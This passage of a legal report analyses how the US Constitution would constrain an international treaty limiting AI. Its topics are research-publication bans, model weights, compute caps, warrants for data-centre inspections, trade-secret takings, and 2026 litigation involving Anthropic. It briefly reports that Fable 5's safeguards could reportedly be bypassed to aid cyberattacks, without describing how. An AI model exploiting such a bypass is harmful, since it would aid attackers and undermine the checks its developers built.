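When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, its first reservation was that Article 20 would not require it to restrict constitutionally protected speech. Article 20 requires states to ban propaganda for war, as well as national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", protects much of what those bans would cover, so the Senate made the reservation a condition of its consent. The United States made a similar reservation to the convention on racial discrimination in 1994.

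A treaty that stopped scientists from publishing AI research would conflict with the First Amendment. A cap on training compute probably would not, because it limits how companies use their computers. Limits on releasing model weights are harder to judge, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

### A treaty does not relax the First Amendment

In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about speech and a treaty obligation, the Supreme Court reaffirmed the principle in *Reid v. Covert* that agreements with foreign states cannot override the Constitution. Three people wanted to display protest signs outside the Soviet and Nicaraguan embassies in Washington. A local law banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring its government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Defenders of the law cited the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which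 obliges the United States to protect the dignity of embassies.

The Supreme Court struck down the sign ban five to three. Justice O'Connor wrote that an interest does not become "compelling" simply because international law recognises it. Congress had also written a narrower law against harassing foreign officials, which suggested that the sign ban went further than necessary.

If a scientist challenged a treaty-based research ban, courts would therefore review it as they would any other federal law. The government could cite the treaty as evidence that many countries consider the danger serious, but it would still have to prove the danger.

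The 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking requires each state to criminalise public incitement to drug offences, subject to its constitutional principles. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let the United States leave AI research papers public without breaching the treaty, but the algorithmic progress that a research ban aims to slow would then continue.

### The tests courts use

A prior restraint is a government order that blocks speech or publication before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints, such as an injunction against a newspaper, from "administrative" ones, such as a licensing system. A licensing system can be lawful if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify a refusal.

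For other restrictions, the test depends mainly on whether the law targets what people say:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to content-based laws, which single out particular subjects or views. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to content-neutral laws that still burden speech. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Many laws pass.

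A law that doesn't affect speech at all needs only a rational basis, which it almost always has.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. They think a system for classifying AI research would be presumptively unconstitutional, but a licensing system for releasing models would be defensible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists the paper on its website as Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, and calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

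### Research papers

The government would find it hardest to restrict papers and lectures. In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration obtained a temporary court order halting publication. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspaper, holding in an unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

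Mark and Scher read the Court as requiring that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That wording comes from Justice Stewart's concurring opinion, which only Justice White joined, so the exact standard is less settled than they suggest. Some of the justices in the majority also stressed that Congress had not authorised court orders blocking publication. A statute authorising such orders for AI research would put the government in a somewhat stronger position than the Nixon administration had.

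*United States v. Progressive* (1979) shows how a statute can help the government block publication of technical information. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act restricted such information and allowed courts to block its release. A federal trial judge stopped publication, reasoning that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

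*Progressive* is only a single trial court's ruling, and its facts also make it weak support for an AI research ban. The article in that case described a weapon whose effects everyone knew. A paper on training models more efficiently would normally cause harm only if someone else obtained enough chips, trained a dangerous model and then misused or lost control of it. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. They recommend that any classification law include provisions to justify the restraint, and think it would need hard evidence to survive.

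Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish. This would avoid a prior restraint, but because the law would still target certain subjects, it would have to pass strict scrutiny. The best precedent for the government is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in how to resolve disputes peacefully. Congress did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the Court limited its decision to speech coordinated with those groups and said it was not approving limits on independent speech, a category that includes a professor posting a paper online.

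### Source code

Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, but unlike a paper, it can also make a computer do something. The leading cases come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a possible weapon and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle along with a paper about it. The government told him he needed a licence. A federal trial court held that the code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two to one. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules.

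*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is more authoritative. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. The court did not decide whether the licence requirement was valid, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under export rules that had since been relaxed.

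Later courts have relied heavily on this second point. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher found that courts also sided with the government in cases on nuclear simulation software and on files for making untraceable guns, though they disagreed about whether the software was speech.

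A ban on releasing ready-to-run code for training models across hidden sites could therefore be constitutional. But it would have limited practical value, because the government still could not stop someone from explaining the method in a paper, and a capable programmer or AI system could turn that explanation back into code.

### Model weights

Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. Engineers discuss training methods, but not the individual values of trillions of parameters. Mark and Scher think courts would probably deny weights free speech protection because weights instruct a machine and do not express ideas to people. They cite the *Bernstein* appeal as support, but that opinion left the status of object code open because Snuffle did not involve any. Their comparison is reasonable, though no court has adopted it.

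Weights might also deserve protection because of what a model produces. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that model outputs are protected speech for two reasons. One is that people have a right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court protected an American's right to receive a Chinese propaganda magazine without having to request it from the post office. The other is that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set limits on what a model will say.

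Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody with free speech rights is communicating when a model generates text, because the company designed the model to produce almost anything and does not know what it will produce. In his view, listeners' rights do not protect the outputs either, because those rights normally depend on there being a speaker.

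*Lamont* is a serious problem for Salib's argument, because the Chinese publisher had no First Amendment rights of its own. He could answer that the magazine still had human writers who meant what they wrote. Barthold's argument about editorial choices is weaker. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised social media companies' moderation as expressive, but Justice Barrett doubted that moderation would always be expressive when an AI system makes the decisions. In 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit against it on free speech grounds. The judge refused, saying the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. The case settled, so no appeals court considered the question.

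Mark and Scher take a middle position. They would protect a model's outputs when a person uses it as a tool for speaking, but would not give the model rights of its own. Courts seem most likely to reach this result, which would protect a novelist who writes with an AI system without necessarily giving the developer a right to release the model's weights.

The government might win even if weights are speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that preventing China from collecting users' personal data was an important goal unrelated to the content of the videos, and it gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about that risk. It also warned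 that its decision was narrow.

A limit on releasing weights would most closely resemble the TikTok law if it applied to every model above a certain size. A rule that let officials block a model because it could explain how to make a biological weapon would be more precise, but Mark and Scher accept that courts might consider it content-based and apply strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder* to argue that the rule could still survive, because a dangerous open model would add to terrorists' resources. But *Holder* excluded independent speech, which weakens the analogy because a developer who releases weights to everyone is not coordinating with terrorists. A crude compute threshold in a treaty could therefore be easier to defend than a careful test of what each model can output.

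### Training on large amounts of compute

Training a model is easier to regulate than releasing one because training communicates nothing. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution took place, even though the closure also stopped book sales. The state was regulating conduct that had nothing to do with expression, so ordinary First Amendment review did not apply.

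A developer could reply that compute is to AI what ink is to a newspaper. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Court struck down a special state tax on paper and ink used by publications. But that tax applied only to the press, and mostly to a few large newspapers. A training cap would cover models for robotics, finance or military planning as well as chatbots, regardless of what their developers wanted to say. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, preventing severe accidents or misuse would very probably count as an important interest. The harder question would be whether a cap of 10^24 FLOP was so low that it burdened much more speech than necessary.

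| Object | Is it speech? | Likely test | Would a ban survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers and lectures | Yes | Strict scrutiny, or the heavy burden for a prior restraint | Rarely |
| Source code | Yes, in the leading appeals court decisions | Intermediate scrutiny if the rule targets what the code does | Often |
| Model weights | Unsettled | Intermediate scrutiny at most, if the rule ignores content | Probably |
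| Training above a compute limit | Probably not | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny | Very probably |

The approval system for mid-sized training runs in MIRI's draft agreement is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than the draft's outright cap. Even a content-neutral permit system for speech needs standards that a court can review. If a judge treated training as expressive, a Chinese inspector's power to refuse a run without giving reasons would fail that requirement.

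Requiring companies to report incidents raises a different free speech issue, because it forces them to speak. Courts usually accept duties to disclose plain facts about a business. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* covers xAI's appeal after a trial court refused to block a California law requiring disclosures about training data. A confidential accident report to the government should be easier to defend than a public disclosure about training data.

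### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The research limits in MIRI's draft are in Article VIII. Besides work on training methods and AI chips, the version on the website of a book by two MIRI leaders, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, restricts research into AI approaches other than machine learning. An international research division can redraw the boundary between "controlled" and "banned" research. The free speech case against the article has four premises:

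1. **The treaty requires the United States to stop private researchers from publishing.** This is less certain than it looks. The clause that mentions "teaching, publishing" says that no "Party" may share banned research, and the parties are governments. Another clause obliges each government to prevent banned research by anyone in its jurisdiction, but does not mention publication. American lawyers could read it as covering experiments only. Other parties would object that public papers defeat the purpose of the ban.

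2. **Papers and lectures are protected speech.** This is sound. The Supreme Court has long treated academic freedom as a special concern of the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think research in companies might receive less protection than academic work, but they still expect the First Amendment to cover it.

3. **The ban depends on content.** This is also sound, because officials would have to read a paper to know whether it described a banned method. If they required approval before publication, the rule would be a prior restraint as well.

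4. **The government cannot justify the ban.** This is true of most of the restricted research. A paper on designing a slightly more efficient chip poses no immediate danger to anyone. Instructions for hiding a large training run from inspectors would be a better candidate for restriction, but a court would still want evidence of the harm. The research division's power to change the categories makes matters worse, since scientists could not be sure what was illegal.

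A general ban on private publication in these fields would therefore almost certainly be unconstitutional, and under *Boos* the treaty would not change that. The rest of Article VIII is easier to defend. The government could refuse to fund banned research, control the supply of chips and prohibit experiments above a compute limit.

The government could also obtain some secrecy by agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. Congress could require similar promises from researchers who want access to government secrets or government-run computing facilities. Patent law also gives the government a narrow power to impose secrecy. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the government has placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents over the decades. But neither method restricts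 researchers who sign no such agreement and seek no patent.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing how far an administration might try to go under existing law. The order covered foreign nationals abroad and those in the United States without permanent residence. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including Americans.

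Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that officials acted after an Amazon researcher reported that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed in a way that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other models shared it.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify an individual company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that Commerce often sends such letters to chip exporters but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce based the letter on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, and on its power under the Export Control Reform Act to impose temporary controls on emerging technology.

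Neither source of authority fits well. Export rules cover foreigners inside the United States only when a company "releases" controlled technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that people who use a model online do not receive its technology, because they never see the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training their own model on them. The essay's reading is still more convincing, because the rules do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the country as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

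The digital rights group EFF, which had challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, objected that code is speech and that people need access to such tools to express themselves. It also criticised the government for controlling Anthropic's models while leaving similar ones under a voluntary testing system. The comparison with encryption is imperfect, because Bernstein wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic was selling access to a service. The lack of clear standards is a stronger objection. If courts treated access to a model as speech, a secret letter with no published criteria would lack the basic safeguards a licensing system needs.

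Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' outputs were informational materials that the government may not control. Three days later, Commerce allowed a list of approved companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and extended this permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce thus partly lifted the restrictions before a court could decide whether access to a model is an export or whether the First Amendment protects it.

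### Retaliation against a company's speech

Anthropic also fought the Defense Department in court in 2026, over a different free speech issue. The company would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would label the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also said military contractors could not do business with Anthropic.

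Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The issue was whether the government had punished the company for its public argument about the safe use of AI, which was protected speech. The decision did not depend on whether Claude or its outputs are speech.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. It said it acted because the company refused to accept a contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the military had accepted the same limits for two years while praising Claude, and Hegseth had attacked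 the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his announcement. She also found violations of due process and of the procurement statute, but stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different conclusion on 25 September about a parallel designation under another statute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion, because the department had included the company in a $200 million contract in July 2025, after it had campaigned for AI safety for years, and acted only when contract talks failed. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, and she did not address the free speech claim.

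Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects a company's advocacy on AI policy. Under a treaty, an American agency could refuse a training permit because the run exceeded the treaty's limit, but not because the developer had criticised the treaty. The two courts disagreed over much of the same evidence, which suggests that companies would have difficulty proving a retaliatory motive.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.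 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites a *WIRED* report that both the California and the D.C. decisions could face years of appeals.

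## Inspecting private AI facilities: searches, trade secrets and property

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and the Fifth requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Both protect companies as well as individuals. Neither rules out treaty inspections of AI data centres, but inspectors will often need a judge's permission to enter, and the government may have to pay for property they occupy or trade secrets they reveal.

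These limits also apply to foreign inspectors. If a federal statute forces a company to admit them, the American government is responsible for the search, and under *Reid v. Covert* a treaty cannot exempt the government from the Constitution.

### When inspectors need a warrant

In constitutional law, a search includes entering private premises to look for information, as well as other intrusions on a reasonable expectation of privacy. A warrant is a judge's written permission to search a particular place. To get one, police must show probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe they will find evidence of a crime there.

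Routine inspectors usually have no such grounds, because they visit buildings on a schedule or at random. Roland Camara refused three times to let San Francisco housing inspectors into his ground-floor rooms without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had a right to refuse. But it held that the inspectors could get an administrative warrant without evidence that he had broken the housing code. They only had to show that his building was covered by reasonable standards for inspecting the area, which could be based on factors such as the area's age and condition.

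The leading case on inspecting companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the employees' area of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the business without any complaint against it, and Bill Barlow, who ran it, turned the inspector away. The Court ruled five to three that the inspector needed a warrant. The government argued that employers would hide hazards while officials obtained one. The Court answered that officials could get a warrant without telling the owner and return unannounced, and that a neutral plan for choosing sites was enough to justify the warrant.

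An AI inspectorate could work the same way. It might choose declared data centres by lottery, weighted towards larger clusters, and a judge could issue a warrant without evidence of cheating. Searches of code and logs would need more care, because the Court said that defining a search's scope is especially important when inspectors want documents.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

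The government can inspect some businesses without a warrant. In November 1982, police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. He had neither the licence nor the records that New York required, and the officers found that several of his cars and parts were stolen. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search six to three in *New York v. Burger* (1987), reasoning that owners in a "closely regulated" industry expect less privacy. Such inspections are lawful only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and needs warrantless inspections to do so. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections, defining their scope and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

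The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use. A Los Angeles ordinance let police read hotel guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the ordinance five to four because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. It also said it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. The Court declined to add hotels because they are not intrinsically dangerous.

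In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little read *Patel* as restricting the exception, but lower courts have not abandoned it. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte*, rejecting the owner's argument that *Patel* had transformed the law.

The best argument for including AI data centres comes from a footnote in *Burger*. The Court repeated an earlier remark that it would be absurd if a new industry with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, could never face warrantless inspections merely because it had only recently been regulated. A developer training the most powerful models could fit that description.

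A data centre fits the exception for closely regulated industries less well. Like a hotel, it is harmless in most of its uses, and federal law does not yet license AI training. Congress would first have to create a full system of permits, records and regular visits, because *Patel* suggests that general business rules are not enough to make an industry closely regulated. Even then, the exception would be much easier to defend for a licensed frontier developer than for a hospital with seventeen H100 chips. It would not help with a warehouse that might conceal a cluster, since inspectors would not know whether the business inside was in the regulated industry. If a rival government could decide when to inspect, the visits would also be hard to describe as regular.

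Congress would therefore be wise to provide for warrants anyway. They cost little, because most owners let inspectors in without one.

### How chemical inspections met the Fourth Amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared plants and challenge inspections of any site that another member suspects. American opponents of the convention thought these inspections unconstitutional. Testimony published by the Cato Institute questioned whether the exception for heavily regulated industries could cover warrantless treaty searches, especially challenge inspections.

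The Senate dealt with the objection when it consented to the convention in April 1997. Condition 28 of its resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997) required the president to certify that, if an owner refused entry, officials would first get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. President Clinton sent Congress the certification the next day (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997), according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

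That did not satisfy every critic. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that inspectors would still demand an exhaustive look at companies' plants, products and files, and noted that the convention's own inspection provisions did not contain the warrant rules. But the convention's verification annex does allow for such rules. It requires a state facing a challenge inspection to give the greatest degree of access, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

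Congress set out the detailed procedure in the 1998 implementing act, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Officials must notify the owner in writing and ask for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must give a judge a sworn statement that the convention is in force, that the site is subject to inspection, that inspectors chose it under the agreed procedures, and what they will examine. If the statement is complete, the judge must promptly issue a warrant. For a challenge inspection, officials must show probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act, using evidence from the accusing country as well as their own. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

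| Safeguard | Senate resolution, 1997 | Implementing act, 1998 | Does the Constitution require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner first | Assumed, since warrants are for cases where the owner refuses | Yes | No, but consent makes a warrant unnecessary |
| Administrative warrant for a routine inspection | Condition 28 | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Criminal warrant for a challenge inspection | Condition 28 | Yes | Unsettled, but likely if the aim is to find evidence of a crime |
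| No samples sent to foreign laboratories | Condition 18 | Yes | No |
| President may refuse an inspection | No such condition | Yes | No |

The act also controls who may attend an inspection. According to the U.S. Code, an FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not accompany the teams. The president can object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection.

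Arms control specialists such as Amy Smithson and Jonathan Tucker criticised the American exceptions for weakening the convention and setting a bad example. Their criticism is most persuasive on the president's power to refuse inspections, which covers "any facility" and could block the most important inspections. The ban on exporting samples is less damaging because inspectors can still enter the site and have samples analysed in the United States.

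The warrant rules are much easier to defend, because they follow from the Constitution and a judge can quickly approve a properly selected routine visit. The convention's record cannot show how much harm the exceptions did, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere. A foreign negotiator of an AI treaty could reasonably accept American warrants but refuse a presidential veto over inspections.

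### The Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections

Congress used a similar procedure for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's Additional Protocol gives its inspectors wider access, usually on 24 hours' notice and sometimes on two hours' or less. The American version entered into force in January 2009.

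A 2006 statute requires officials to seek the owner's consent and lets them apply for an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. When the protocol requires access within two hours, they may enter without consent or a warrant, but only where the Fourth Amendment allows it. Congress left the courts to decide when an inspection on such short notice is constitutional. An AI treaty that required surprise inspections would face the same uncertainty.

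The American protocol also excludes activities of direct national security significance, and the United States decides what qualifies. Other countries could tolerate this because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors have no need to search for a secret American bomb. AI inspectors, however, would be looking for secret American training runs, and an exclusion that broad would let the Pentagon hide one.

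### When the government must pay

A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's training code, data selection methods and records of failed experiments can qualify.

The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data before they could sell their products. The agency used Monsanto's data when it considered competitors' applications, and the law allowed it to disclose some of the data to the public. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency violated that guarantee. From 1978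 the statute stated how the agency might use companies' data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, so it had no claim for data it submitted from then on.

Congress could offer AI developers the same bargain by making code inspection a condition of a training permit. But *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits such bargains. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the Court rejected the argument that being allowed to sell raisins was a special benefit that justified the requirement. Permission for a dangerous training run is closer to a pesticide registration, but a company training a small medical model would argue that its business is more like selling raisins. The bargain also does not cover a company that needs no permit but has old code that inspectors want to read.

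Showing code to an inspector who must keep it confidential should not destroy a trade secret. But the company would have a strong claim if the code reached a competitor.

Physical access raises a separate property claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year took the growers' right to exclude others and therefore required compensation. But Chief Justice Roberts added that ordinary health and safety inspections generally are not takings. The government may make access a condition of a permit if the condition is related and proportionate to the risk. Periodic visits to check a licensed training run would probably meet that test.

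Permanent equipment is harder to justify without payment. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that even a small cable television installation on a New York apartment building was a taking, because it occupied the owner's property permanently. A tamper-proof camera bolted to a server rack could lead to a similar claim. The compensation might be tiny, though, as New York's authorities later set it at one dollar for such cable installations.

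### Moving AI chips into monitored centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would require every cluster larger than sixteen H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until there are more reliable ways to monitor them from within. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry.

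How much the government would owe depends on what it does with the chips. If it monitored them where they stood, it would owe little beyond payment for permanent equipment. If it ordered a company to move them to another building but left the company in control, the company could claim that the regulation went too far. Courts would weigh the company's losses, its reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the rule. Governments usually win under this test.

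If the government took possession of the chips, it would almost certainly owe their value. The raisin growers in *Horne* won even though they kept a right to some of the proceeds from the raisins they gave up. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so a cluster of 100,000 would cost the government roughly $3 billion. The treaty might have lowered the chips' market price by then, but owners would argue that the government should not profit from a fall it had caused.

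The training cap alone would be less likely to require payment. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers and other bird parts, including those acquired before the law protected the birds. The owners lost the most profitable use of their property but could still keep it or charge people to see it. Under MIRI's draft, companies could similarly still use their chips to run existing models, which is a large business.

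The Fifth Amendment does not prevent any of these measures. Owners can normally sue for compensation in the US Court of Federal Claims but cannot stop a lawful taking. Congress would have to decide whether monitoring a centre is worth the cost.

### Foreign inspectors ask for training code

Suppose the United States has ratified MIRI's draft and Congress has passed an inspection act modelled on the one for chemical weapons. A company in Virginia has approval for a 19-day training run on 512 H100s. Each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so the run will use about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the draft's cap. Chinese members of an inspection team ask to see the training code and logs.

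Inspectors have a good reason to want the company's code and logs as well as a chip count. The draft limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, and the code and logs could show whether the company started from an existing model or a new one, which the number of chips cannot.

An American official first asks the company for consent. The company might refuse, or it might offer what arms inspectors call managed access. For example, the inspection team could read the logs on a company computer without copying them, with irrelevant parts of the code hidden. If that answered the team's question, the official would not need to go to a judge.

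If the company refuses a routine inspection, the official applies for an administrative warrant and must show that a neutral procedure selected the site. The application should list the files the team wants. The chemical weapons act bars inspectors from "research data" unless the convention requires access. An AI statute that copied this wording would invite disputes over almost everything in a laboratory, so the treaty should explicitly require access to training code and logs.

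A contested challenge inspection is much harder. China would have to supply evidence good enough for probable cause, and might not want to reveal how it got that evidence. The chemical convention gives the host state up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, while MIRI's draft gives it only 24 hours. A judge can rule that quickly but may refuse a warrant. The United States would then be in breach unless the AI treaty, like the chemical convention, allowed for constitutional limits on searches.

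Confidentiality needs its own rules. Showing controlled source code to a Chinese inspector can count as an export even inside the United States, so Congress would have to authorise the disclosure. Federal law already makes it a crime for American officials to leak trade secrets, but a foreign inspector might have immunity. Under the 1997 Senate resolution, if an international inspector leaked American business secrets and caused losses, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution to the organisation unless the president certified within 270 days that the organisation's head had waived the inspector's immunity. This threat might influence an international organisation that depends on American money, but it would not influence an inspector employed by the Chinese government.

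The company would probably receive no compensation for an ordinary inspection under the terms of its permit. If a foreign inspector gave the code to a Chinese competitor, *Monsanto* would support a claim for compensation, but the company would first have to show that the American government was responsible for the inspector's act. The chemical weapons act avoids this problem by letting owners sue the United States for takings by international inspectors. An AI act should do the same, although a stolen training method would be hard to value and the compensation could be enormous.

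### Checking compliance with less access to secrets

Inspections would raise fewer of these problems if inspectors could check compliance without reading code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes approaches based on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people, such as whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined cheating.

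| Method | What inspectors learn | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location and approximate size of a data centre | Very little |
| Chip sales and power records | How many chips a company has and how hard they may be working | A subpoena or warrant if the company objects |
| Devices in or beside the chips | Whether the chips are training models or running them | Continuous searching, and permanent equipment on private property |
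| Repeating part of a training run in a sealed computer | Whether the company's logs are accurate | The company must hand over code and data, even if no person reads them |
| Interviews and auditors inside companies | Plans, methods and unpublished research | Trade secrets, privacy and the right against self-incrimination |

Satellite images require the least access to a facility. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the government did not need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from the air. But images from above cannot show what a data centre's computers are doing, and power records can show that the computers are busy but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

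The research ban would require the most intrusive checks, because a promising algorithm may need few chips. Besides interviews and embedded auditors, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* suggests monitoring some researchers' employment and whereabouts. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them, unless the government gives them immunity. Tracking researchers' movements through their phones would usually require a warrant under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The article promises to keep as much sensitive information confidential "as possible", which is a weak assurance for a company whose secrets may appear in reports to a council that includes China.

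Devices that report only how a chip is being used are the most promising compromise for the training cap, but they would still require legal authority. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a tracking device to a suspect's car and used it to monitor his movements. A device on a server collects information in a similar way, and a warrant for a single visit would not cover years of monitoring.

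Congress could reduce the difficulty by requiring companies to report regularly on chip use, with the device as a check on the reports' accuracy. The Court has upheld reporting duties, including a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. Congress could also require manufacturers to build the device into new chips. Buyers would then know about it before they paid, which would weaken any claim that the government had later occupied their property. Owners of the millions of chips already in use would have a stronger claim.

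## Withdrawal and the durability of commitments

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty capping AI training, and a new president thinks the cap is a mistake. The president could lawfully withdraw by giving notice and waiting for the treaty's notice period to end. The president could also keep the United States in the treaty but let American companies exceed the cap, which would be a breach. Or Congress could repeal the statute that enforces the cap, which would free companies from it under domestic law but leave the United States bound under international law.

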